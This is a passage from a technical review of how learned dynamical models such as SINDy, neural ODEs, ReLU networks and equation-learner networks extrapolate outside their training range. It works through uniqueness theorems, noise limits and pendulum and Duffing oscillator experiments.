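fits the recording exactly whatever the value of $k$. At a state with some other energy $E$, it adds a false acceleration of $k(E-E_0)$. A second recording at a different energy $E_1$ removes the ambiguity, because the extra expression would have to vanish on both curves. A still larger library brings it back if it contains all the terms of the product $(E-E_0)(E-E_1)$.

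Sparse regression can also settle the choice, since $-\sin\theta$ alone has fewer terms than the version with $k$. But the law with the fewest terms is sometimes wrong. Göring and colleagues tested SINDy on a fifth-degree polynomial field in the plane with two closed cycles, the unit circle and another inside it. Given all polynomials up to the sixth degree, SINDy recovered the field from a trajectory that started inside the circle, but not from motion on the circle. On the circle, the field reduces to $\dot x=2y,\ \dot y=-2x$, a harmonic oscillator with one term per equation, so minimizing the number of terms favours it over the true law.

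They also prove that it is always possible to make the answer unique by deleting terms from the library. That answer will be wrong, though, if the true law includes one of the deleted terms.

In a repeat of the test, the field mixed sines and cosines with powers. SINDy succeeded when its list of terms included the sines and cosines and the trajectory satisfied no algebraic equation. It failed when either condition was not met.

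### Why smooth vector fields remain undecided

The other main theorem of Göring and colleagues concerns all vector fields with continuous first derivatives. Infinitely many of these fields have no error in the recorded basin but are wrong in another. The theorem requires only that the motion in the unrecorded basin does not eventually lead from every region to every other.

The proof builds the wrong fields from the right one. Choose a small patch in the unrecorded basin, away from its attractor. Let $\Lambda$ be a bump function, which is smooth, equals 1 in the inner part of the patch and equals 0 everywhere outside it. Let $s$ be a field with an attracting resting point in the inner part of the patch. Then set

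$$g=f+\Lambda\,(s-f).$$

The field $g$ equals the true field $f$ outside the patch, so the recorded basin is unchanged. In the inner part of the patch, $g$ equals $s$, and motion that starts near the false resting point ends there. Each choice of resting point gives a different wrong field.

Neither more data from the recorded basin nor a different loss function can exclude any of these fields, and a wide enough network can approximate each of them closely on a bounded region. However, the class also contains $f$, and the theorem doesn't establish how common the wrong fields are or how often training finds one. A training method that selected $f$ over all the patched versions would extrapolate perfectly. The theorem therefore proves that something other than the data must determine which field is selected, but experiments are needed to measure how well actual training selects one.

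### The Duffing experiments

Göring and colleagues ran their main experiments on a Duffing oscillator with the equations

$$\dot x=y,\qquad \dot y=-\tfrac12\,y+x-\tfrac1{10}x^3 .$$

It comes to rest at $x\approx3.16$ or $x\approx-3.16$, depending on where it starts. The training data were four trajectories of 4,000 points each, all from one basin. Three types of model learned from them:

- a recurrent network with piecewise-linear units and 1,116 trainable parameters;
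- a reservoir computer, which is a recurrent network with fixed random connections in which training adjusts only the output weights, here 1,000 of them;
- a neural ODE with two layers of 40 tanh units and 1,842 parameters.

Göring and colleagues trained each type of model 50 times and tested it from a grid of 100 starting states across both basins. All three types reproduced the motion in the training basin but failed to generalise to the other one. Often the model lacked the second attractor, so motion that started in the second basin ended at the resting position it had learned in training. They also proved that an error of this kind is proportional to the size of the missing basin.

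They then gave the recurrent network more and more data from the same basin, and its errors levelled off at a high value. When the additional data came from both basins, the errors fell quickly. All three architectures learned the whole system from trajectories in both basins, with statistical errors of 0.0014 for the recurrent network, 0.0021 for the neural ODE and 0.0027 for the reservoir computer. Each hypothesis class therefore contains good models of the complete oscillator, but training on one basin does not lead to them, for reasons covered in the later discussion of training. These networks are also tiny by current standards, so this failure does not require millions of weights.

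All three types of model also missed the unrecorded attractor in a Lorenz-like system that has two separate chaotic attractors. These models were larger, with up to about 30,000 trainable parameters. The neural ODEs did worst, with trajectories that diverged for many of the starting states.

SINDy generalised from one basin to the other in both systems when its library contained the right powers, up to the third for the Duffing oscillator and up to the second for the Lorenz-like system. Richter and Kilbertus's plain library did very badly in the other Duffing basin, but it also had errors of about half the signal on familiar motion. Their result doesn't conflict with this one, because the theorem applies only to models that fit the recorded basin perfectly.

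### Missing terms and surplus terms

When Göring and colleagues removed the cubic term from the Duffing library, SINDy produced a field that was at best correct locally. The oscillator has three resting points: two stable ones and, between them, an unstable one at $x=0$. Without the cubic term, the force on a motionless mass is a quadratic function of $x$, which has at most two zeros, so no choice of coefficients can give both stable points.

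The quadratic that best matches the force close to $x=3.16$ is about $-0.95x^2+4x-3.16$. It has the correct value, slope and curvature there, but it puts the unstable point at 1.05 instead of 0. At the other resting position, where the true force is zero, it gives $-25$, so the model sends the mass towards minus infinity. This quadratic has less expressive power than any of the networks, and its prediction in the second basin is worse than sending everything to the known attractor.

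Göring and colleagues warn against including every term that might matter, because a library that is too large leaves the problem "underspecified". As the proof of the library theorem shows, this happens because every added term creates new combinations that might vanish along the data. With noise, a combination that nearly vanishes is enough to leave the problem underspecified.

For a library of powers up to degree $k$, the Chebyshev polynomial $T_k$ gives the most that an error can grow outside the training range. $T_k$ has degree $k$ and stays between $-1$ and $1$ on the interval from $-1$ to $1$. Outside this interval, it grows as fast as any polynomial of degree $k$ with the same bound can. If the pendulum data stop at 0.2 radians, an angle of 3 radians is 15 times the training range, so an error of size $\delta$ on the data can grow to $\delta\,T_k(15)$.

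| Highest power in the library | Possible growth of an error between 0.2 and 3 radians |
|---|---|
| 1 | 15 |
| 3 | 13,455 |
| 5 | 12 million |
| 9 | 10 trillion |

A ninth-degree polynomial can match the sine to within 0.005 at 3 radians, so powers up to the ninth are expressive enough. But an error of one part in ten trillion on the small swings could still shift the prediction at 3 radians by about 1. A library that stops at the third power is far less sensitive to noise, but it can't represent the sine that far out. When the library contains only powers, adding terms reduces the error from missing terms but increases the error from ambiguity.

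Sparsity helps if the library contains the sine, because that one term can replace five others. But if the library also contains $x$, distinguishing the sine from $x$ takes thousands of small-swing measurements at the noise level in the opening example.

### Uniqueness for larger classes of laws

*Symbolic Recovery of Differential Equations* (Scholl, Bacho and colleagues, 2022) works out the cases between the two extremes of libraries and smooth vector fields. *The Uniqueness Problem of Physical Law Learning* (2023) is a shorter version of that paper.

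One of their examples is a solitary wave in shallow water, which solves the nonlinear Korteweg–de Vries equation. The wave keeps its shape while it travels at a constant speed $c$, so it also solves the much simpler equation $u_t=-c\,u_x$, which describes any shape moving at that speed. A learning algorithm trained only on this wave has no basis for choosing between the two equations. Since taller solitary waves travel faster, a recording of two waves of different heights would exclude the simple equation, much as data from a second energy do for the pendulum.

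Their general criterion extends the argument about library coefficients to any class that is closed under addition and subtraction. The data determine the law exactly when no nonzero function in the class vanishes on all of the data. Applied to particular classes, the criterion gives these conditions:

| Class of laws | When exact data determine the law |
|---|---|
| Linear | No linear combination of the input quantities vanishes on the data |
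| Polynomial | No nonzero polynomial vanishes on the data |
| Analytic | It is sufficient that the data fill a region with nonzero volume |
| Smooth, or merely continuous | Only if the data come arbitrarily close to every possible state |

The condition for smooth laws is almost impossible to meet. For any closed set of states, there is a smooth function that is zero on that set and nonzero everywhere else. If the set contains all the observed states, adding this function to the true law changes nothing on the data. Scholl and colleagues take this as a reason to work with smaller classes of functions.

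The class of analytic functions is very large, but the data can still determine the law within it. A function is analytic if, near every point, its Taylor series converges to it. Polynomials, sines and exponentials are analytic, and so is any network with tanh units. A bump function isn't, because an analytic function that is zero throughout some region is zero everywhere. Exact measurements of pendulum swings at all energies up to a 30-degree swing fill a patch of state space with nonzero area, so they also determine an analytic law at 170 degrees, by analytic continuation.

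A single trajectory is a curve with no area, so the volume condition of Scholl and colleagues doesn't settle whether it determines the law. For a frictionless pendulum it does not, because the energy is analytic and constant along the curve. Subtracting that constant from the energy gives a function that is zero on the curve, and adding this function to the law doesn't change the fit. For a damped Duffing oscillator, whose trajectories spiral into a resting point, one entire spiral does determine the law among analytic ones. Let $H$ be the difference between two analytic laws that agree along the spiral. The spiral crosses every straight line through the resting point infinitely often, at points that approach the resting point, and $H$ is zero at each crossing. An analytic function of one variable whose zeros accumulate at a point inside its domain is zero everywhere, so $H$ is zero on every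 such line. These lines cover the plane, so the two laws are identical.

In principle, one exact and endless trajectory from one basin determines the Duffing law in both, even if the class contains every analytic vector field. The true field and the tanh neural ODE that failed on it are both analytic, so a perfect fit to such a trajectory would have made the model right in the second basin too. The wide range of functions it could represent was therefore not enough by itself to cause the failure. The actual fit was close but not perfect, so the model's accuracy in the second basin depends on how much a small error on the data can grow with distance.

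*Robust identifiability for symbolic recovery of differential equations* (Hauger and Scholl, 2024) extends the theory of uniqueness to noisy data. It gives thresholds for judging whether a recovered equation is unique and whether the data are too noisy to tell. *Symbolic recovery of PDEs from measurement data* (2026) lists it among the few studies of uniqueness for methods that recover an equation's form as well as its parameters.

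### How noise limits the distance

In *Stable extrapolation of analytic functions*, Demanet and Townsend (2016) worked out how far an analytic function of one variable can be extrapolated from noisy samples. The samples are equally spaced between $-1$ and $1$, each with an error of at most $\varepsilon$, and the task is to predict the function at some $x>1$.

The answer depends on how the function behaves for complex inputs. An analytic function extends from the real line into the complex plane, and it may blow up at some point there even if it is perfectly well behaved for real inputs. Draw the largest ellipse with foci at $-1$ and $1$ inside which the extended function has no such point, and let $\rho$ be the sum of its two semi-axes. If the function stays below 1 in size within the ellipse, the best achievable error at $x$ is about

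$$\frac{\varepsilon^{\alpha(x)}}{1-r(x)},\qquad r(x)=\frac{x+\sqrt{x^2-1}}{\rho},\qquad \alpha(x)=-\frac{\log r(x)}{\log\rho},$$

up to constants and logarithmic factors. The exponent $\alpha$ equals 1 at the edge of the data and falls to 0 at $x=(\rho+1/\rho)/2$, where all control over the error ends.

For $\rho=3$ this limit is at about 1.67. With noise of one part in a million, the formula gives an error of about 0.02 at $x=1.25$. At $x=1.5$ it gives an error above 1, so the estimate is useless for a function that never exceeds 1. Measurements a thousand times more accurate would make the error about 13 times smaller at $x=1.25$, but only 2.4 times smaller at $x=1.5$.

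Demanet and Townsend reach this accuracy by fitting a polynomial whose degree can be higher when there is less noise, but must not exceed half the square root of the number of samples. They also prove that no other method can do substantially better. Their proof constructs a function that stays within $\varepsilon$ of zero on the whole sampled interval and then grows as fast as the formula allows. Zero and this function fit the same data, so every method must be wrong about at least one of them. If the errors can be any values up to $\varepsilon$, extra samples do not help beyond a certain number. If the errors are independent and Gaussian, averaging reduces their effect, but only in proportion to the square root of the number of samples.

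This limits any method that assumes only that the law is analytic, with a given $\rho$ and a given bound on its size. The limit applies to both a tanh network and a large library of powers. The sine has no point where it blows up, so there is no fixed maximum distance for extrapolating it, but the accuracy needed still rises steeply with distance, as the Chebyshev figures show. Extrapolating further requires a stronger assumption about the form of the law.

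### Networks that assemble formulas

Ordinary libraries make such an assumption, but the user has to write down each term in full. Martius and Lampert tried to relax this requirement in *Extrapolation and learning equations* (2016) with the equation learner (EQL), a feed-forward network whose units compute sines, cosines, products and other simple functions. Stacking layers produces formulas that nobody listed beforehand, such as $x_2\cos(2\pi x_1)$. After the first quarter of training, a penalty on the size of the weights starts to push most of them to zero. Late in training, the method removes the penalty, holds the negligible weights at zero and refits the others. Martius and Lampert then choose, from the trained networks, one that fits well and has few active units.

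They trained EQL on 1,000 noisy points from a pendulum, with angles and angular velocities between $-2$ and $2$. Within this range, all the methods they compared had errors close to the noise level of 0.01. EQL found the sine in the pendulum's equation, and on points up to twice as far out its error was 0.016, against 0.364 for an ordinary tanh network and 0.18 for support vector regression, a standard method that fits a sum of local bumps.

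EQL also includes the sigmoid units standard in ordinary networks, which, as Martius and Lampert point out, makes its architecture a superclass of those networks. So the model that extrapolated better had the richer set of building blocks, although the networks in this test were small. It did better because the sine was available and the method favored formulas with few parts. This is hard to reconcile with the view that expressive power causes poor extrapolation.

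In a further test with the formula $\tfrac13\big((1+x_2)\sin(\pi x_1)+x_2x_3x_4\big)$, nine of ten runs settled on an approximation that failed outside the training range, with an average error of 0.35. Without the cosine units, the network always found the right formula and the error fell to 0.011. The true formula was simpler than the approximation, so the selection rule would have chosen it if training had found it, but the extra cosine units made the search harder. With another formula, the preference for simplicity itself led to the wrong result. The network replaced $x_2\cos(2\pi x_1+\pi/4)$ with a sum of two waves that used five active units instead of six and was accurate for $x_2$ between $-2$ and $2$, which happened to cover the test range.

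The equations for a pendulum hanging from a sliding cart contain a division by $1+\sin^2\theta$, which EQL couldn't express. Without that operation, its error far from the data was 0.180, hardly better than the ordinary network's 0.195. Close to the data, its error was 0.062, about three times the ordinary network's 0.018.

Sahoo, Lampert and Martius (2018), in *Learning Equations for Extrapolation and Control*, added division to the last layer of EQL. For the cart-pendulum, the new model's median error outside the training range was 0.06, compared with 0.17 for EQL without division and 0.18 for an ordinary network, but one run in ten had an error of 4.2. Eureqa, a symbolic regression program that evolves formulas by mutation and recombination, had a median error of 0.19 and a worst case of 17.2.

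Analyticity alone cannot guarantee good predictions far outside the training range in this system. The cart-pendulum law becomes infinite at the imaginary angles $\pm0.88i$, where $\sin^2\theta=-1$. For training angles between $-1$ and $1$ radian, this gives $\rho\approx2.2$ and puts Demanet and Townsend's extrapolation limit at about 1.33 radians, though that limit does not apply to a model with the correct formula.

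The new version, which kept the cosine units, also solved the problem on which nine in ten earlier runs had failed. This supports the view that the earlier difficulty came from the search. In a cart-pole control experiment, the model learned from two random 20-second runs in which the pole mostly hung down. A controller using this model swung the pole upright and balanced it in most trials, although the upright position was far outside the training range. With an ordinary network as the model, the controller only swung the pole around.

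The method of Sahoo and colleagues uses some information from outside the training range. At intervals during training, it samples inputs from the wider test region, without their correct answers, and penalises implausibly large outputs. For the cart-pendulum comparison, they also used measured answers from outside the range to select among trained models. In other experiments they used about 40 such points. On eight randomly generated formulas, the median error was below 0.05 for six when they used the 40 points, but for only three when they did not. The points also helped Eureqa, whose median error on the hardest of the hand-written formulas fell from 0.85 to 0.18.

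These results agree with the uniqueness theory. Several formulas fitted the training range about equally well, and simplicity was such an unreliable way to choose between them that Sahoo and colleagues dropped it as a criterion once they had points outside that range. A few of these points were enough because the candidates' predictions differed so much there. Scholl and colleagues list newer symbolic regression methods that search for formulas with reinforcement learning or with transformers trained on synthetic examples. A better search may find the right formula more often, but it does not change which formulas fit the data equally well.

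Using the same 40 points to select among ordinary networks helped little. Their median errors on the random formulas stayed between about 0.5 and 1.9, because every candidate was wrong outside the training range.

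## What a trained network computes outside its training range

In the tests by Sahoo and colleagues, all the ordinary networks failed to extrapolate. This is some evidence against the view that networks have too many possible continuations outside the training range, because a large and varied set should include a few good ones. Trained networks may instead have too few. Far from the data, most continue as a straight line or a constant, depending largely on the activation function.

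### Straight lines along every ray

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, proved a result of this kind for ReLU networks with one hidden layer. Pick a direction $v$ and move outwards from the origin, so that the input is $tv$ with $t$ growing. The slope of the network's output $f$ along this ray approaches a constant $\beta_v$:

$$\left|\frac{f(tv+hv)-f(tv)}{h}-\beta_v\right|\le\frac{C}{t}\qquad\text{for every } h>0 .$$

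Both $\beta_v$ and $C$ depend on the training data and the direction. The theorem assumes a squared loss and an infinitely wide network with randomly scaled initial weights, trained by gradient descent in infinitesimally small steps. In this limit, called the neural tangent kernel (NTK) regime, the network's prediction is a weighted sum of similarities between the new input and the training inputs, so we can write down the trained function and study it far from the data.

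The output follows a straight line far from the origin because few ReLU units switch on or off there. Each unit is on or off according to the sign of $w\cdot x+b$, and the output is linear wherever no unit switches. Far from the origin, $w\cdot x$ is usually much larger in magnitude than $b$, so the direction of the input almost entirely determines which units are on. At distance $t$ along a ray from the origin, only units whose boundary lies within an angle of roughly $1/t$ of the ray can still switch, and their share shrinks as $t$ grows.

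Every finite ReLU network has finitely many linear pieces, so it becomes linear far enough along any direction. In practice, it matters how soon this happens. Xu and colleagues trained networks of two or four layers under more than 2,000 combinations of data and settings. For each network, they followed 5,000 random directions from the edge of the training range to about ten times its radius beyond, and fitted a straight line to the predictions. The line accounted for more than 99% of the variation in over 96% of cases. That threshold is less strict than it sounds, since a line fitted to a perfect parabola would account for about 96% of the variation over the same distance, but the plotted examples also straighten out close to the data.

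So a network that can fit many different shapes inside its training range is limited to a nearly straight line along each ray outside it.

### A parabola and three activation functions

Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, trained networks with one hidden layer of 64 units on $x^2$ for $x$ between $-3$ and 3, then evaluated them out to $\pm6$. All the networks fitted $x^2$ almost exactly within the training interval.

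Outside its training range, a ReLU network extends its last linear piece. If it was trained to fit $x^2$ on inputs up to $x=3$, where the slope is 6, its prediction continues roughly as $6x-9$. At $x=6$ this line gives 27 instead of 36, and the shortfall, $(x-3)^2$, grows without limit.

If a network's hidden units use the sigmoid, an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1, its output must level off. In this case, the output kept rising past 9, the value at the edge of the data, until the hidden units saturated and it leveled off near 20 on one side and 23 on the other.

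GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU common in transformers, multiplies $x$ by the probability that a standard normal variable is below $x$. One such unit is flat on one side and grows linearly on the other, which might suggest that the whole network does the same. But a network fitting a symmetric curve normally needs units facing both ways. The sum of two opposite units is

$$x\,\Phi(x)+(-x)\,\Phi(-x)=x\,\operatorname{erf}\!\big(x/\sqrt2\big),$$

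where $\Phi$ is that probability and erf is the error function, which tends to $\pm1$. The sum therefore grows like $|x|$ in both directions. In the trained network, 34 units faced one way and 30 the other, and the outer slopes were 5.50 and $-5.93$. At $x=200$ it predicted about 1,100, against a true value of 40,000. Fourteen of 15 further GELU networks also grew on both sides. The exception fitted poorly, and all its units faced the same way.

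Between $-6$ and 6, GELU followed the parabola more closely than ReLU or the sigmoid, so an activation function that is wrong at large distances can still be the best choice at shorter distances.

More data from the same interval improves the fit without changing this behaviour. Rocha and colleagues trained a fixed-width ReLU network on 5 to 150 evenly spaced points. As the number of points increased, the error inside the interval fell from 0.399 to 0.052, while the number of bends the network used rose only from 10 to 12. The extra data mostly improved the placement of the bends, and fitting it did not require any bends outside the interval.

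### When a straight line is the right answer

The function $|x|$ is a control for this explanation. It consists of two straight lines that meet at zero, so a ReLU network trained on an interval around zero can extrapolate it with almost no error by extending its outermost linear pieces.

Rocha and colleagues derive two conditions from such cases. Representability requires the hypothesis class to contain the true function, and observability requires the data to determine which member of the class it is. For a ReLU network, they take observability to mean that every corner of the target lies inside the training range. For example, a ReLU network can represent a sawtooth with fifty teeth exactly, but if the training data cover only three teeth, it will not produce the other forty-seven.

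The two conditions are not quite enough for correct extrapolation, which also depends on how training treats the parts of the network that the data do not constrain. Xu and colleagues trained ReLU networks on $|x|$, and some extrapolated it correctly while others, with different settings, failed. Data from a bounded interval never determine $|x|$ uniquely among ReLU networks, because a network can contain a unit that outputs zero at every training point and becomes active outside the interval. Such a unit has no effect on the fit and receives no gradient, so gradient descent leaves its weights at their initial values.

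When the true law is linear in several variables, extrapolation also depends on which directions the training data cover. In the NTK regime, a ReLU network's predictions converge to the linear law at every input as the number of training samples grows, provided the training region extends in every direction from the origin. A cube around the origin meets this condition. When Xu and colleagues fixed one input at 0.1 throughout training, or allowed it only positive values, errors outside the training range were much larger.

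Ordinary linear regression in $d$ variables needs only $d$ independent examples, whereas the smallest set that Xu and colleagues prove sufficient for a network has $2d$, made up of $d$ perpendicular directions and their opposites. They attribute the stricter condition to the greater expressive power of networks. That power does make extrapolation harder here, although enough well-placed data removes the difficulty.

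### Supplying the nonlinearity of gravity

If trained networks continue linearly, one remedy is to change the inputs so that the remaining task is linear. Xu and colleagues tested this on three stars moving under gravity. They used a graph network, which applies one small network to every pair of objects, adds up the results and passes the sum to a second small network. From the masses, positions and velocities, it had to predict each star's velocity one time step later. That velocity is approximately

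$$v_u+C\,\Delta t\sum_{w\ne u} \frac{m_w\,(x_w-x_u)}{\|x_w-x_u\|^3},$$

where $m$, $x$ and $v$ are mass, position and velocity, the sum runs over the other stars, and $C$ is a constant.

The 10,000 training examples came from simulated orbits in which all the stars were at least 30 metres apart. One test set had distances of 1 to 20 metres, and another had masses drawn from a range twice as high. Gravity at 1 metre is 900 times as strong as at 30 metres, which is far outside the training data. With the original inputs, the network did not extrapolate well to either set. Xu and colleagues then supplied the fraction inside the sum as an extra input for each pair of stars. The network could already compute this fraction from the masses and positions, but supplying it left only linear steps to learn. Errors outside the training range fell substantially, while errors inside it changed less.

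The experiment supports the explanation, but the researchers supplied nearly all the physics, so the network had to learn little more than a constant and two additions. The test also covered only one time step, so it does not show how well the model would do over a rollout.

### Limits of the class and habits of training

Rocha and colleagues draw a general criterion, which they call exactness at inference, from the parabola, $|x|$ and cases from logic. By this criterion, a model generalises outside its training distribution only if it computes a representation "structurally equivalent" to the mechanism that generated the data. They add that when a model has several parts, an output inherits the limits of every fitted component used to compute it, but not those of other components. In the gravity experiment, a formula supplies the inverse-square law, and the fitted parts only need to represent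 a linear function correctly.

The criterion is hard to dispute if predictions must hold at every distance from the training data. But it is too strict for predictions a moderate distance away, where an approximation can still be useful, as the GELU network was near the edge of its data. Demanet and Townsend's formula gives the accuracy possible in such cases.

The criterion also does not explain why a network trained on small pendulum swings fails at 170 degrees. A pendulum's positions all lie on a circle, which is bounded, so a wide enough ReLU network can match the sine at every position to any accuracy. Some ReLU networks would therefore be right at 170 degrees, but training on small swings does not produce them. The architecture limits the shapes a network can represent at unlimited distance, but within the pendulum's range the limit comes from training.

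Reducing the complexity of the network class does not by itself ensure good extrapolation. Hong and Kratsios (2024), in *Bridging the Gap Between Approximation and Learning*, constructed a class of ReLU networks that can approximate every function with Lipschitz constant at most $L$ on the unit cube, and whose Rademacher complexity stays bounded however deep and wide the networks become. Networks can therefore be this flexible and still have a controlled generalisation gap, contrary to what the bound of Gao and colleagues might suggest. Outside the cube, however, the best guarantee Hong and Kratsios give is that the error is at most $L$ times the distance from the cube, plus the small error inside it. For the pendulum's acceleration $L=1$, so with training data up to 30 degrees, the error bound at 170 degrees is about 2.4. This bound is useless because the true acceleration never exceeds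 1.

### Networks that level off

Layer normalisation, a standard component of transformers, rescales the values within a layer to a fixed mean and spread. In *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025) studied its effect in the NTK regime. Without it, the average output of ReLU networks grows without limit for some training sets. A single normalised layer anywhere in the network keeps the average output bounded across all inputs.

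(The printed bound grows with the square root of the largest training value, which cannot be right, because doubling all the training values doubles the prediction. Following the steps of the proof gives a bound proportional to the largest value itself, which is still finite.)

Ziomek and colleagues fitted small ReLU networks to a sine, a straight line and a parabola. Outside the training range, plain networks continued the trend at the edge of the data, while normalised ones soon flattened out. Flattening keeps the output stable but can make it less accurate. On the straight line, the plain network continued correctly and the normalised one did not. Ziomek and colleagues also show that the guarantee of bounded output applies to the weights that gradient descent reaches but not to every setting that minimises the training loss, so the bounded shape again depends partly on training.

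*Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) found that as image and text inputs became less like the training data, predictions drifted towards one constant, close to the best prediction that ignores the input. For a squared loss, that best prediction is the average of the training answers. The pattern appeared across eight datasets, three loss functions, and both convolutional networks and transformers.

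Kang and colleagues attribute the drift toward a constant output to the network's internal layers. Training aligns each layer's weights with the few directions that familiar inputs produce. Unfamiliar inputs produce signals that overlap less with those directions, so the signals weaken from layer to layer until the network's constant terms dominate the output. The resulting output is close to the best constant prediction.

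Some inputs outside the training range move a network's predictions away from the constant instead of toward it. Images altered to fool a network had this effect, and they produced stronger internal signals than ordinary images. Adding speckled noise to photographs of faces also moved an age-estimating network's predictions away from the constant. The network estimated higher ages for noisier photographs, and Kang and colleagues suspect that it treated the uneven texture as wrinkles.

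This drift seems to contradict the straight lines of Xu and colleagues, but the difference can be explained by how the inputs leave the training data. Xu and colleagues move inputs ever further along a fixed direction, which makes them larger. Blurring, rotating or redrawing a picture mostly turns the input towards unfamiliar directions without making it much larger, and the theoretical analysis by Kang and colleagues covers only inputs of length at most 1. A ReLU network without constant terms doubles its output whenever its input doubles, so even an unfamiliar picture would give a large output if scaled up far enough. Rocha and colleagues attribute the difference partly to normalisation layers, which restrict the size of internal signals. This is a weaker explanation, because Kang and colleagues saw similar trends inside networks with and without those layers.

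A pendulum released at a higher energy usually leaves the training range through larger angles and speeds, so the drift toward a constant prediction is more relevant to models that work from video. PredRNN's still picture of the swinging rod was such a prediction, but it may have had a different cause. When the rod's position is uncertain, a model also minimises its squared error by averaging over the possible positions.

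### Structural variability

Dakhmouche and Gorji (2025), in *Why Can't Neural Networks Master Extrapolation?*, offer another version of the view that networks have too few shapes. They classify functions by the differential equations they satisfy. An exponential satisfies $y'=y$, while a sine needs a higher-order equation, $y''=-y$. A model has high structural variability if its building blocks satisfy many different kinds of equation. Dakhmouche and Gorji argue that ordinary networks extrapolate poorly because they repeat one kind of block.

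Their remedy is to add together several sigmoid subnetworks of different depths. These are the mean squared errors outside the training range:

| Test | Standard network | Subnetworks of mixed depth |
|---|---|---|
| Sine | 1.172 | 0.082 |
| Complex periodic function | 1.592 | 0.416 |
| Quadratic | 0.218 | 0.149 |
| tanh | 0.0018 | 0.0076 |
| Electricity data, window 0.79 | 15.01 | 11.54 |
| Electricity data, window 1.57 | 14.17 | 11.07 |
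| Electricity data, window 2.36 | 13.24 | 11.51 |
| Electricity data, window 3.14 | 12.18 | 12.04 |

The sine result was a large improvement, but the error on tanh quadrupled, though it remained small. Tanh levels off, which suits a standard sigmoid network, so there was little to gain. On the electricity data, the advantage shrank from 23% in the shortest window to 1% in the longest. The results are averages of three runs, with no measure of spread.

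The theory behind the remedy is weaker than the results. According to Proposition 1, if a family of models has building blocks that do not cover the classes of variability, some smooth function fits the data closely but is arbitrarily far from every model in the family. The proof makes this condition precise by assuming that every model in the family satisfies the same linear differential equation with constant coefficients. For example, all linear combinations of $\sin x$ and $\cos x$ satisfy $y''+y=0$.

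A family of universal approximators cannot meet this condition. The solutions of one such equation form a small closed set of functions, whereas universal approximators come arbitrarily close to every continuous function on the interval. The proposition's conclusion is false for them. Even a single sigmoid unit fails the condition, because solutions of these equations are finite at every complex input, while the sigmoid blows up at $i\pi$. The proposition therefore does not apply to the networks in the experiments.

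The proof also contains a gap. It starts with a function $g_0$ far from every model and then corrects it at the $n$ data points to bring it close to the measurements, but it limits each correction to $\varepsilon/n$. With ten data points and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the correction can move the function by only 0.01 at each point. If $g_0$ equals 5 where the measurement is 0, the corrected function still equals 4.99 there. The required fit fails wherever $g_0$ initially differs from the measurement by more than $2\varepsilon/n$. Full-size corrections on very narrow bumps would repair the proof, because narrow bumps barely change the averages that separate the function from the models. The proposition is then true, but still only for families that exclude neural networks.

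Proposition 2 does apply to networks, and it adds a rate to van Nuland's result: a tanh or sigmoid network with one input approaches its constant exponentially fast. The informal version places this at the border of the training domain, but the proof covers only the limit as the input goes to plus or minus infinity, and the rate depends on the weights. For example, the one-unit network $100\tanh(x/100)$ is almost identical to $x$ on training data between $-1$ and 1. It gives 9.97 at $x=10$ and 76 at $x=100$, and it settles at 100 only much further out. Convergence to a constant at infinity therefore gives no information about predictions just beyond the boundary.

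Proposition 2 also applies to the mixed-depth network, because that network is a sum of sigmoid networks. Its output must therefore level off, so its better score on the sine can only come from continuing the curve more accurately over a limited distance.

### Activation functions that repeat

A network whose output becomes a straight line or a constant outside its training range cannot continue a wave there. *Neural Networks Fail to Learn Periodic Functions and How to Fix It* (Ziyin, Hartwig and Ueda, 2020) makes this point and proposes units that compute $x+\sin^2 x$. A layer of these units produces a straight line plus a sum of waves, so it can keep oscillating outside the training range. The linear part makes the units easier to train than pure sines.

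Xu and colleagues tested pure cosine, tanh and quadratic units. Networks extrapolated well when the activation function resembled the target, so tanh units extrapolated tanh well but other functions badly. Even when the target was tanh, the training range had to be wide enough. Quadratic units extrapolated a quadratic in two-layer networks but not in four-layer ones, where the stacked squares produce polynomials of higher degree. Cosine units were so hard to train that Xu and colleagues tried them only on functions of one or two variables and left out the networks that fitted poorly. Martius and Lampert had similar trouble training their cosine units.

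A periodic unit must also learn the right frequency. If the frequency is off by 1%, the predicted wave is half a cycle out of step after 50 cycles, when its error is largest. That error is at most twice the wave's amplitude, whereas the error of a straight-line continuation grows without limit.

### What the continuation does to a rollout

Suppose a model has learned the pendulum's acceleration perfectly up to 30 degrees on either side. Beyond that it continues either as a straight line with the slope it had at 30 degrees, as a ReLU network might, or as a constant, as a tanh network eventually would. At 170 degrees the straight line gives $-2.62$ and the constant gives $-0.5$, instead of $-0.17$. Solving for the motion gives the following results, in the units used earlier:

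| Start | True pendulum | Straight continuation | Flat continuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released at 90° | Period 7.4 | Period 6.6 | Period 10.1 |
| Released at 170° | Period 15.3 | Period 6.7 | Period 13.8 |
| Pushed from the bottom at speed 2.5 | Keeps turning over the top | Turns back at 151° | Turns back at 373° |

The flat continuation comes close to the right period at 170 degrees only because two errors partly cancel. It pulls too weakly at intermediate angles and too strongly near the top. At 90 degrees, less of the error cancels, and the period is 36% too long.

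The last row shows a more serious fault. A real pendulum has a balance point at the top, where gravity stops pulling it back and starts pulling it over. Neither model has such a point, so the force always pulls the pendulum back towards the bottom, and it can't keep rotating however hard it is pushed. In the flat model, the pendulum goes around slightly more than once and then rotates back.

Training on larger swings, up to 120 degrees, changes the error. The restoring force is already weakening at 120 degrees, so a straight-line continuation from there reaches zero at 219 degrees instead of 180. Beyond 219 degrees, the predicted force pushes outwards and grows with distance. A pendulum with enough energy to pass this false balance point does not rotate normally, because its angular distance from that point doubles about once per unit of time.

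Even so, the way the learned vector field continues outside the training range limits how fast a rollout can diverge. If the field stays bounded, the state's speed is bounded too. If the field grows linearly, the state can grow exponentially but cannot become infinite in a finite time. With a polynomial library it can, and in the quadratic model of the Duffing oscillator, the position of the mass goes to minus infinity in a finite time.

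If a network predicts the next state directly and its output flattens outside the training range, it maps all sufficiently distant states in a given direction to nearly the same next state, even when they belong to pendulums with quite different energies. A network that predicts the change in the state avoids this problem, because a flat output moves all those states by nearly the same amount and so keeps them distinct.

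### Replacing an angle with its sine and cosine

*Symplectic ODE-Net* gives the network $(\sin\theta,\cos\theta)$ instead of $\theta$, which removes much of the problem. These inputs stay on the unit circle, so the predicted acceleration cannot grow without limit as the pendulum turns. The true acceleration, $-\sin\theta$, is also a linear function of the new inputs, the kind of function that ReLU networks can extrapolate correctly.

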